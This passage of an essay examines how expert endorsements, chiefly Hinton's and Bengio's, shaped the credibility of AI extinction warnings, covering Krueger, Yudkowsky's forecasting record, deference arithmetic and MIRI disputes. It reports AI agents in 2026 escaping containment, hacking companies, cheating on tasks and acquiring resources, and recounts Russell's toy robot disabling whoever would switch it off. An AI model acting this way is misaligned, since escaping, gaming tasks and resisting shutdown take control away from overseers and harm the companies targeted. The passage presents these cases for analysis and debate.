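Russell wrote an AI textbook, so prejudice against outsiders can't explain what happened to him. According to Krueger, Russell spoke about the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. In April 2014, he wrote in an article with Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all."

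Krueger was excited and thought this should have ended the claim that no serious person was worried. But the deep learning researchers around him, who could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, dismissed Russell as a computer scientist of the wrong generation. They called him "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches before machine learning in which programmers tried to write out intelligent behaviour by hand as rules and symbols.

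This helps explain why the news of May 2023 felt so decisive to people who had made the case for years. Skeptics who counted only the opinions of deep learning researchers still had to count Hinton's and Bengio's. Yet the argument was hardly better in 2023 than when Russell made it. If colleagues ignored it when it came from Russell but listened when it came from Hinton, much of what changed was the speaker's rank. Krueger is describing only his own part of the field, though, and researchers elsewhere may have taken Russell more seriously.

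Krueger also writes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the risks in those years because deep learning had long been the underdog and was finally succeeding. This explanation is too simple for Hinton, who already had doubts about controlling AI when the New Yorker profiled him in 2015.

By 2016 open mockery had become less common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out, and a top machine learning conference had held its first workshop on the subject. Krueger calls this the "respectful response" era, but he found it almost as strange. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and mention their own work on computer vision. He felt people were politely changing the subject, as they might with a member of a cult. He was disappointed, because he had thought AI safety was finally becoming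 mainstream.

### Where the extinction statement came from

Krueger later told Canadian legislators that he had initiated the one-sentence extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The preamble closely matches his experience. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers as saying that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to overcome this obstacle. Krueger had spent ten years among researchers who, he said, feared that raising the topic would hurt their careers.

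In his memoir, he presents the statement as the end of a story that began with colleagues calling him crazy. He writes that the world's leading AI experts had signed something "validating my concerns about human extinction." Bengio, who had argued with him eleven times on the mailing list, signed it.

Krueger's satisfaction is justified, within limits. The signers endorsed a priority, but they gave no probability, date or account of how an AI system would get out of control. The Center for AI Safety described them as a coalition of AI experts with philosophers, economists, physicists, climate scientists and others, and few of them can have shared a detailed theory of the danger. So the statement almost completely vindicates anyone who had said the subject deserved attention, but it gives little support to anyone who had said AI would destroy the earth.

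### Right about the danger, wrong about the machines

Krueger was worried because he thought deep learning would work. Yudkowsky became worried much earlier, and doubted neural networks for years. This has led to the awkward objection that Yudkowsky, the best-known early advocate, may have been right to worry but wrong about almost everything technical.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, set out Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a year before Hinton's warning. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that exceeded human abilities between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team designed a programming language called Flare to build it, and announced that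 the language contained concepts never seen before.

The most relevant example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with some deep insights produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and its abilities then increase extremely fast. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in not much more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and what Hanson called content, roughly data. Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, but Garfinkel thinks his side has held up better, because recent progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

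Garfinkel had gone over the classic arguments before, including the brain-in-a-box scenario, in a long interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He thinks the arguments Yudkowsky had by the early 2010s suggested a real risk but had important gaps. Many of them assumed a very sudden takeoff, a premise that a number of researchers no longer find convincing. Yudkowsky nevertheless recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% at the time.

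Garfinkel labelled his examples cherry-picked and expected a fuller survey to reflect better on Yudkowsky. After a long argument in the comments, he conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve, but he maintained that Yudkowsky had a pattern of dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued that being early can be a sign of overconfidence, because a person can reach a view before everyone else by adopting it before the evidence supports it. That applies to anyone who feels vindicated.

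One commenter replied that people who work on new questions will have mixed records, and that those who look more reliable have mostly never made a big claim. The commenter thought people should listen to someone like Yudkowsky mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that effective altruists' gradual movement towards his views was better evidence than Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that effective altruists had already settled whether to take AI risk seriously, and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

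That exchange took place before Hinton or Bengio began warning about AI, and it shows how little their support could help some of the people who welcomed it. Outsiders were still asking whether the subject was respectable, and Hinton and Bengio answered that question. Effective altruists were arguing about the size of the risk, and Hinton didn't settle that, because he has given estimates both above and below 50%.

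Clara Collier raised a related complaint in Asterisk magazine, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were hand-coded, and he didn't think deep learning had much potential. Collier credits him with admitting that this was a mistake. But she objects that the new book, which is about deep learning, reaches the same conclusions as before, and that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed." She also thinks the new technology might weaken their case, because today's most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, which contains human values and ways of thinking.

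Yudkowsky does not seem to have bet on symbolic AI, the old approach that people held against Russell, though critics sometimes go so far as to say he did. In a 2008 essay he wrote that systems of that type would not produce general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon". An effective altruist who remembered him favouring symbolic AI in Facebook discussions later found the old comments and withdrew important parts of the claim.

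A LessWrong commenter who had followed neural networks at the time gave a more convincing version in 2023. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. His main objection was that they were black boxes, which nobody could make safe enough to trust with great power, and researchers still can't explain what goes on inside them. He was wrong about the timing, but so was nearly everyone else. In 2008 even an enthusiast like Schmidhuber could show little more than a win in a contest to recognise handwritten digits. The commenter thought that only Shane Legg of DeepMind got the timing right, but that Legg had been wrong about other important things.

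Neural networks became powerful sooner than Yudkowsky expected, and he overestimated what a few people with a clever idea could do without much computing power. The second mistake is more serious, because his scenario of a sudden intelligence explosion in a basement depended on it.

### Whether the argument depends on the technology

Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI, answered critics like Collier on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that Yudkowsky's view had never depended crucially on the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning. He argued that any system capable enough to end wars or cure ageing would be very hard to make safe, because the great majority of possible systems with that much ability don't care about people. In his view, deep learning makes this worse, since the problem was already hard for machines built from familiar parts and engineers now grow systems they don't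 understand. He compared Yudkowsky's wrong guesses to those of a spectator watching a game against Stockfish, the chess program, who may fail to predict any of its moves and still be sure that it will win.

The comparison is useful but limited, because people trust Stockfish to win after watching it win thousands of games. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the confidence has to come from the argument. That makes it important to know which steps of the argument hold for every kind of machine.

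Bensinger and colleagues argue, without naming any technology, that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such systems would be lethal. The first two steps look independent of the method used to build the system. The third looks much less so, because a system's goals depend on how people build it. MIRI's own conclusion applies to systems built with methods like the current ones. Collier challenges the third step with the point about human text, and Sabien replied that the book and its online supplement had already dealt with it.

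Another commenter accused Sabien of defending the claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, when MIRI had published a book saying it would almost certainly kill everybody. Sabien said he believed both. The commenter was right that these are different claims, and the reply about technology is a much better defense of the milder one. Someone who reasoned in 2008 that a far more intelligent machine would be hard to control, whatever its design, has little to take back. But those who were nearly certain of extinction need to explain how they knew what training would do to the goals of a kind of system they hadn't expected.

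The objection mostly doesn't apply to Krueger, who expected deep learning to succeed, never thought superintelligence would necessarily seek power, and based much of his case on competition between people.

### How secure the feeling was in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved.

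*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an MIT Technology Review article from late that year, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and one researcher, Jeffrey Ladish, thanked God for the extra time. The longer timelines had not made them doubt the cause. Russell said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that people in AI used to expect AGI in many decades and now mostly expected it within 20 years.

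Russell's answer works for Russell, who was giving his warning when most of his colleagues thought human-level AI was far away. It works less well for Bengio, who acted on the reasoning only when his forecast shortened. A modest delay would hardly affect Bengio's position, but a stall in progress would have removed his main reason for changing his mind without affecting Russell's argument.

Hinton told the interviewer that the biggest change in recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous. He gave the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Warnings about AI were getting more attention, and by late 2025 this was the kind of vindication that safety researchers could claim with the most confidence.

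The events of summer 2026 provided a different kind of evidence, about what AI systems did rather than what famous people thought. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of how the book had aged, reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and got onto the internet, and that by July they were hacking other companies. It also reports that large groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed hacks by their own agents, of four companies in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's.

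These incidents support the argument Krueger quoted to Bengio's mailing list, that systems pursuing a task will get around whatever stands in their way. They also weaken a LessWrong reader's 2023 objection that language models had turned out to be more like question-answering machines than like what people had feared, though the reader wondered whether training them to plan would change that. But the incidents don't settle the forecast of extinction, because the systems didn't kill anyone or take over.

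They did change how the danger felt to some people who already accepted the argument. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum admits they were fairly skeptical deep down that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years. The writer had found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but had done little about them. Some people who looked vindicated in 2023 may have been just as unsure in private.

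By that autumn, several of the field's veterans rated the risk very high. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Soares told Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI ends normal life within a year at perhaps 20%, counting wars and other collateral damage as well as death. Even people who have worked on the problem for years disagree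 widely about the harm, and they aren't always estimating the same outcome.

Krueger didn't sound triumphant in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026) that the AI industry's plan to slow down didn't go nearly far enough.

Many outsiders remained unconvinced. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom, so that a reader can accept the first as a proper field and reject the second. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, disputed even the claim about attention, arguing that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other.

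## How much a famous scientist's agreement should count

People cite Hinton and Bengio for two purposes. Sometimes they are arguing that AI is probably dangerous because two scientists who understand neural networks as well as anyone alive think it is. At other times they are only answering the claim that no serious person worries about this. A remark like "even Hinton is worried" fits either purpose, and speakers rarely say which they mean.

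It takes much less to answer a skeptic who claims that no serious expert is worried. A single counterexample refutes that claim, however many other experts disagree. jai used the pioneers this way in the video script about their warnings. LeCun had called it a "simple fact" that the people who are terrified of AGI rarely build AI models. jai pointed to Hinton and Bengio, who shared LeCun's prize, and to the heads of the three leading AI labs. jai concluded that people could still object to the idea that AI is a serious danger, but not on the ground that experts ignored it.

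It is harder to treat the pioneers' opinions as evidence about AI itself. Doing so requires having some idea of how likely Hinton would be to worry if there were nothing to worry about, and taking LeCun's disagreement into account too.

### The question after the Nobel Prize

Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October 2024 (Meyer, *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, 2024). A LessWrong post about the awards, *Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton Awarded Nobel Prizes* (2024), predicted that the prize would strengthen Hinton's reputation, which people were already using to amplify his warnings. The writer added in a footnote that Hinton's public claims about AI had seemed disappointingly shallow, though the reporting might have been to blame, and that it wasn't clear which policies he supported.

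In *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, another LessWrong user asked the forum ten questions and insisted they were sincere. The user asked whether people mentioned Hinton because he persuades the public or elites, or because they thought his worry was strong evidence. Other questions were whether his worry counted as evidence because he is so intelligent, has private information, or has good arguments, and whether people had moved further towards his view than towards LeCun's.

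The user had been confused about this since 2023. Neither man's opinion had changed the user's estimate of the risk much, and the user had never mentioned either man when discussing whether the risk was real. The user guessed that people cared about Hinton only because he helped with outreach, which would explain why activists seemed to care about him more than researchers did.

Most of the people who replied agreed, at least roughly. One thought Hinton's worry shouldn't much change the views of anyone with a sophisticated understanding of the situation, but was a fairly clear signal to outsiders that the concern is credible. Another wrote that Hinton's concerns are stronger evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly" than that it is correct. This commenter argued that Hinton's involvement makes it hard to dismiss the worriers as nerds who think AI is magic or entrepreneurs talking up their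 investments, because he clearly has deep technical knowledge, is very smart, doesn't seem to be otherwise insane, and has no obvious personal stake in frightening people. The commenter conceded that Hinton probably owns a lot of Google shares but didn't find that convincing as a motive.

A third commenter thought Hinton's views had no bearing on the arguments themselves. The commenter thought Hinton was probably less confused than LeCun but hadn't explained his reasoning in much depth, and had essentially said only that making something much smarter than us, without knowing how to control it, might go badly. Someone objected that Hinton had also argued that digital systems learn better than brains do. He had, but that is a reason to expect machines to overtake people, and the commenter had been asking for reasons to expect disaster afterwards.

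One commenter replied that Hinton, with a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, is "the ultimate appeal-to-authority". The commenter admitted that citing him was not very rational, but thought that dismissing an idea because it was unfashionable was even less rational. Citing him is a fair defence when the other person has brought up status first, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the idea is true.

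Hinton may see his role in much the same way. A commenter recalled a Q&A at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, where Hinton said he wanted to retire and had no plans to do safety research. According to the commenter, Hinton said he gave interviews because he thought that was how he could help most, and because he liked seeing himself on TV.

Only one reply clearly defended the idea that Hinton's opinion is evidence. It came from someone who works on AI, who thought that Hinton might have seen unreleased models at Google, and that understanding how the risk could arise requires understanding the underlying algorithms. Private knowledge would be an excellent reason to defer to Hinton, since other people couldn't get it from his arguments. But Hinton says that comparing large language models with brains changed his mind, and anyone can examine that comparison.

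### An illustration with invented numbers

Deference means adjusting one's belief because an expert holds a view, without judging the argument oneself. Some illustrative numbers help show when this makes sense. Suppose someone who has never studied the subject thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk to humanity. Suppose also that a pioneer of deep learning would have a 60% chance of warning the public if the risk is serious, and a 20% chance if it isn't, because famous scientists sometimes get carried away.

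In 1,000 worlds like the outsider's, the risk would be serious in 100. The pioneer would warn in 60 of those and in 180 of the other 900. The risk would therefore be serious in 60 of the 240 worlds with a warning, so hearing one should raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 10% to 25%.

Then the outsider learns that LeCun disagrees. Suppose he would dissent with probability 0.4 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it isn't. He dissents in 24 of the 60 worlds where the pioneer warned correctly, and in 144 of the 180 where the warning was a false alarm. The risk is therefore serious in 24 of the 168 worlds where he dissents, or about 14%. The outsider is still a little more worried than before anyone spoke, but most of the effect of the pioneer's warning is gone. LeCun's dissent doesn't help the skeptic who said that no serious expert was worried, because Hinton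 still is.

A listener who already knows the arguments can see which one persuaded the pioneer, and knows that it tends to persuade intelligent people who think about it, even if it has a flaw that nobody has found. So the pioneer would be fairly likely to warn either way, say with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.5 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the warning then comes in 60 of the 100 where the risk is serious and 450 of the 900 where it isn't, so the listener's estimate rises only from 10% to about 12%. The LessWrong user who started the discussion reported a similarly small change.

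In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel says it is reasonable to defer to people you respect, especially if you don't yet know much about AI or haven't spent much time scrutinising the arguments. A newcomer can therefore reasonably respond to the same announcement quite differently from a researcher who knows the arguments well.

The calculation assumes that, whether or not the risk is serious, one man's warning doesn't make another's dissent any more or less likely. That is doubtful for these three men. LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. They may share blind spots from working together, or LeCun may have hardened his position because his old colleagues were getting so much attention for theirs.

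The assumption matters even more when Hinton and Bengio are counted as two separate warnings. If Bengio's warning were independent of Hinton's and had the same probabilities, it would raise the outsider's estimate that the risk is serious from 25% to 50%. But the two men talk to each other, and Bengio thanked Hinton for comments on his best-known post about the danger. If Bengio, once Hinton has warned, has a 0.8 probability of warning when the risk is serious and 0.6 when it isn't, his warning raises the estimate only to about 31%.

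Outsiders also tend to hear from whichever scientists are worried. If three pioneers decide independently whether to warn, each with the original probabilities, the chance that at least one does is about 94% when the risk is serious and 49% when it isn't. Somebody who learns only that "a godfather of AI" has warned about it, and doesn't know what the others think, should therefore put the chance of serious risk at about 18% rather than 25%.

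If a pioneer's warning raises an outsider's estimate, hearing no warning has to lower it, from 10% to about 5% with the numbers above. This is awkward for safety researchers who had been making the case for years. If they now tell outsiders that Hinton's alarm is strong evidence, they should admit that outsiders who noticed in 2015 that hardly any leading deep learning researchers were alarmed also had some evidence on their side, and were wrong only if they treated it as conclusive.

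### Whether building neural networks makes someone a good judge of the danger

The 0.2 in the illustration is the chance of a false alarm. Nobody knows the real figure, which depends on whether being good at building neural networks makes someone good at predicting what superintelligent ones would do. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum post, discusses this question. The writer's friend had never found alignment researchers' arguments convincing, but was persuaded after hearing Hinton that May. The writer wondered whether the friend should have changed his mind so much because of one expert.

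Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have each worked on deep learning for 30 to 40 years. The writer thinks this experience earns them as much trust as any other expert in the field, but no more, because the people who build the newest models know those models better. By the writer's count, the three men had produced only one big paper in the previous five years, on SimCLR, a method from Hinton's group.

The pioneers' opinions deserve more weight because of their track record. When the three began their careers, most AI researchers preferred symbolic methods, and neural networks made little progress from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. The three persisted and turned out to be right, which puts them among the few AI researchers whose predictions about AI came true. For the same reason, the writer would give less weight to researchers whose approaches had not gone as far, whether or not they worry about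 AI. Examples are Judea Pearl, who is worried and is known for Bayesian networks, and Melanie Mitchell, who isn't worried and worked on genetic algorithms.

The writer then argues that the pioneers deserve somewhat less credit than this. They chose neural networks because the networks resembled the brain, but the networks probably work because they can represent information in a very large number of dimensions. Backpropagation is also quite unlike how brains learn. On this view, the pioneers were right partly for the wrong reason, which makes their next prediction less reliable.

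Finally, the pioneers did not foresee the speed or direction of AI progress in the three to five years before the post. Hardly anyone else did either, so this lowers everyone's authority. The writer thinks that no one is a real expert on the future of AI, whereas physicists could predict what an atomic bomb would do and climatologists can forecast warming.

The writer concludes from this that people who want to defer should give the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but should give any single expert less weight than they would in most other fields. The friend shifted his view too far, but his mistake was understandable because a scientist of the same rank in another field would have deserved that much trust.

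A commenter challenged a writer's claim that the pioneers had been right for the wrong reason. The commenter pointed out that the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because it was so capable, and that the designs they found were also very capable. The commenter also asked whether the writer thought the brain's abilities had nothing to do with high-dimensional representations. The writer replied that the pioneers had still been copying the brain's structure and had not worked out from first principles how such networks would improve with more data and computing power, but admitted that this was a high bar.

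The commenter was probably right. The brain was the only working example of general intelligence, and without a theory, copying a working example is a sensible way to search. Few successful forecasters in any science could show that they had derived their predictions from first principles.

In the same reply, the writer gave a detail that seems to count in Hinton's favour. Hinton had been looking since the 1980s for an alternative to backpropagation that was closer to biology, and in 2022 he produced one, called the forward-forward algorithm. According to the writer's account of a later interview, Hinton became concerned about superintelligence while working on the algorithm, when he realised that backpropagation was going to be better than anything modelled on the brain. If so, he changed his mind because research he cared about had disappointed him, which makes a false alarm less likely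 than if he had been swept along by the excitement over ChatGPT. But his realisation tells us much more about how capable AI could become than about whether people could control it.

The post also gives the same authority to three pioneers who disagree. An outsider can learn from it how much to trust them as a group, but not in which direction to revise an opinion.

When famous scientists disagree, one way to weigh their opinions is to look at what they disagree about. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes an interview in which Harry Lambert of the New Statesman asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position. Hinton first answered that LeCun thinks it's rubbish. He then said that it all came down to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and that he believes it does. He took LeCun to think that a system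 has to act on the physical world to understand it, and replied that this would be very tough on astrophysicists, who can't act on black holes.

When Hinton was asked for an argument, he offered a colleague's opinion. The rest of his answer is more useful than either man's reputation, because an outsider can consider whether understanding requires action without knowing which scientist has won more prizes. Hinton may also have overstated the question's importance, since the AI agents that hacked several companies in the summer of 2026 did so whether or not they understood anything.

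### Refusing to defer

Some long-time safety researchers objected on principle to deferring to experts, and had done so when most experts disagreed with them. In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Yudkowsky's story about meeting Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't adjusting his estimate at all towards those of smart people who expected AGI later than he did. Many people at Open Philanthropy then expected it around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he did not consider those people his epistemic peers. As he remembers it, Aschenbrenner gave him a look of contempt and walked away.

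Zvi explains that two people are epistemic peers if, given the same information, neither has reason to presume that the other is the worse judge. When peers disagree, they should roughly split the difference until they have explained their reasons. After that, each should evaluate the other's reasons. Zvi adds that a smart, informed person's sincere belief can stop being evidence for someone who has thought enough about both the question and why that person believes it. The well-read listener who moves only from 10% to 12% illustrates the same idea.

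The principle is easy to abuse, because anyone can decide that the people who disagree with them must be poor judges. Zvi calls this the obvious mistake and recommends judging sources by the quality of their arguments and their record of testable predictions. Yudkowsky's confidence looks more justified now, since many people, including Aschenbrenner, have radically shortened their forecasts. But at the time of that conversation, a listener who hadn't studied the subject had no good way to tell Yudkowsky from a crank who also refused to defer to anybody.

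People who share Zvi's view can't consistently tell a skeptic to believe in the danger because Hinton does, but they can tell a skeptic who already relies on expert opinion to count all the experts, including Hinton. These two arguments are easy to confuse, as a dispute about MIRI showed.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's standing

Late in 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, mostly to alert the public and policymakers to the danger of superintelligence. The comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum turned into an argument about Yudkowsky, who had doubted deep learning for years and was now warning about it. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user who wanted MIRI's appeal to face much more scrutiny, wrote that Yudkowsky had no training or research experience in deep learning, and that some experts said he misunderstood even its basics. Bouchard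 thought this mattered a lot because whether systems built with deep learning would kill everyone depends on how they work.

Sabien, who was working for MIRI, replied that it isn't reasonable to rule somebody out because some experts do, since you can find someone with credentials to say almost anything, and that it is more responsible to look at the balance of expert opinion. Sabien thought experts were fairly split on Yudkowsky, and that plenty of respected people, including many who disagree with him on other questions, considered him worth listening to. Sabien trusted Hinton, who has reservations about Yudkowsky's views but doesn't think a lack of technical expertise is reason to dismiss him out of hand.

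Bouchard answered that Sabien had changed the subject, because experts' views on existential risk in general didn't settle whether Yudkowsky understood deep learning. Someone could believe that AI might well destroy humanity within 20 years and still think Yudkowsky wasn't competent to discuss the technical side. As far as Bouchard knew, Hinton had commented only on Yudkowsky's broad claims about the danger and had never vouched for his technical knowledge. Bouchard asked for examples of prominent deep learning experts who had done so, and none appears in the thread.

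Bouchard was right that Hinton's support doesn't extend to everyone who has warned about AI, just as a respected doctor's agreement that a disease is spreading doesn't certify everyone else who has said so. Sabien's smaller point was also reasonable. Hinton's attitude is some evidence that Yudkowsky isn't a crank people can ignore, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's account of how training shapes an AI system's goals is correct.

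Bengio supplied a line of praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI's fundraising post lists him among the scientists and academics who praised it, along with the geneticist George Church and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Unlike Bernanke, Bengio is qualified to assess how well Yudkowsky and Soares understand neural networks, but a line of praise doesn't show that he did so.

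Sabien also argued that the split among experts was itself alarming. Nuclear physicists don't differ wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand nuclear physics. AI experts do differ wildly, and the optimists' plan relies on techniques that nobody has invented yet, so Sabien thought ordinary people were right to feel uneasy. Sabien also found it very strange that the burden of proof fell on critics of such a powerful technology rather than on its developers.

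This is a good argument for caution, and it doesn't depend on whether Hinton or LeCun is the better judge. It fits less well with MIRI's own position. If nobody understands the technology well enough to settle the disagreement, nobody is in a good position to be nearly certain of extinction, and Bouchard was objecting to that near-certainty.

Another commenter said that none of this affected their view. They thought anybody paying attention between 2005 and 2015 could have seen that extinction from AI was a serious possibility, although most experts at the time considered superintelligence too far off to care about. Most people in the commenter's college effective altruism group had worried about AI well before machine learning experts did, and the commenter would be no more optimistic if the experts were still dismissive. This is at least consistent, since the commenter didn't count the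 experts' earlier disagreement against the argument either.

Sabien agreed at once that people who can assess the arguments don't need to appeal to a consensus. Sabien had meant only that those who defer should "defer reasonably", and edited the earlier comment to make clear that its advice about weighing expert opinion was for them. After the edit, the case for MIRI depended very little on Hinton. Forum readers deciding whether to donate still had to judge Yudkowsky's reasoning themselves or find somebody they trusted to do it.

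### Using the names

Advocates started using the pioneers' names within weeks of Hinton's resignation. In late May 2023 Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". (Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic.) Brownell (2023) reports in *Doom, Inc* that Tegmark asked Brena to sign the extinction statement and wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize" debate about AI's most severe risks.

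Tegmark was open about his purpose, and the names were well chosen for making a subject respectable. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the institute, told Brownell that the institute had contacted people in its network because the statement reflected a goal they shared with the Center for AI Safety.

But invitations like this make the list of signatures weaker as evidence. Some of the people the organisers and their allies approached later knew which famous scientists were already involved. If a researcher signs partly because Hinton has, the new signature adds little to what Hinton's shows about the danger. This is the same independence problem as before, but with more than 350 people instead of three. It weakens the reply to skeptics much less, because a scientist who signed after seeing Hinton's name was still willing to sign.

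The famous names got Brena to consider the statement but didn't convince him, and he turned the invitation down. He had signed the March letter asking for a pause because he worried about lost jobs and companies taking people's data without consent. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little scientific basis, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

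They had even less effect on Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer. He told Brownell that he had refused when Bengio approached him about the March letter. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and found their scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He was extremely disappointed in both Hinton and Bengio, who he thought had no worthwhile arguments either.

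Sutton's refusal shows the risk of relying on expert endorsements. He was one of the ten researchers on Scott Alexander's 2015 counter-list. Like some of the others on it, he may have taken extreme outcomes seriously all along without finding them frightening. Whether or not his views had changed, an advocate who had asked the public to defer to him in 2015 would have had a problem eight years later.

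The scientists' fame did matter to people who already agreed with them. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada, had been worried about AI since he read about the subject in 2015. He told Brownell that the open letters from Bengio, Hinton and others had played a huge role in changing the conversation, and that it was gratifying to know that "we weren't crazy." The pioneers' agreement is good evidence that people with these worries were sane.

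Hinton's name still lent credibility to warnings about AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed him, and many people saw Hubinger's remarks as a blunder or a scare tactic to promote the company shortly before it sold shares to the public. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios responded that influential people in AI had held similar views for years. Its first example was Hinton, whom it called "the Nobel-winning 'godfather of AI'" and who estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

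Hinton was a good person to quote against the charge that the warnings were marketing, because he had left Google three years earlier and doesn't work for Anthropic. Amodei, whom Axios also quoted, was a much worse choice, since he runs Anthropic, the company people suspected of stirring up fear. Axios's list was less useful for judging how likely extinction is. Hinton's estimates have varied widely, and Axios cautioned that people in AI labs may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

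## Whether the newcomers repeated or replaced earlier arguments

A famous convert may reopen debates that earlier advocates consider closed, or pass on a simplified case that opponents find easy to attack. The public may also learn his version and forget the original. Long-time safety researchers and other forum regulars wrote a good deal about Bengio reopening old debates and less about simplification. There is very little evidence that Hinton's or Bengio's version has replaced anyone else's.

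### The coffee argument of 2019

Irritation about repeated debates predated the 2023 warnings. In September 2019, LeCun shared on Facebook a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell disputed this in the comments, and Bengio acted as a kind of moderator. Ben Pace then copied the exchange to the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for researchers, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

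Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Russell described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person will switch the robot off with probability p unless the robot first presses a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1, leaving the button alone is worth 1 − p on average, while pressing it is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button however small p is, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

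Zador replied that killing people is risky because they may retaliate. Suppose retaliation stops the robot with probability r. Pressing the button is worth 1 − r, and the robot presses it only if r is smaller than p. This is a fair objection to applying the toy model to the real world. But it is reassuring only while people can retaliate effectively, and Russell was worried about machines much more capable than people.

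LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards. If something went wrong, he said, they could add new terms to the machine's objective, attack it physically, or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

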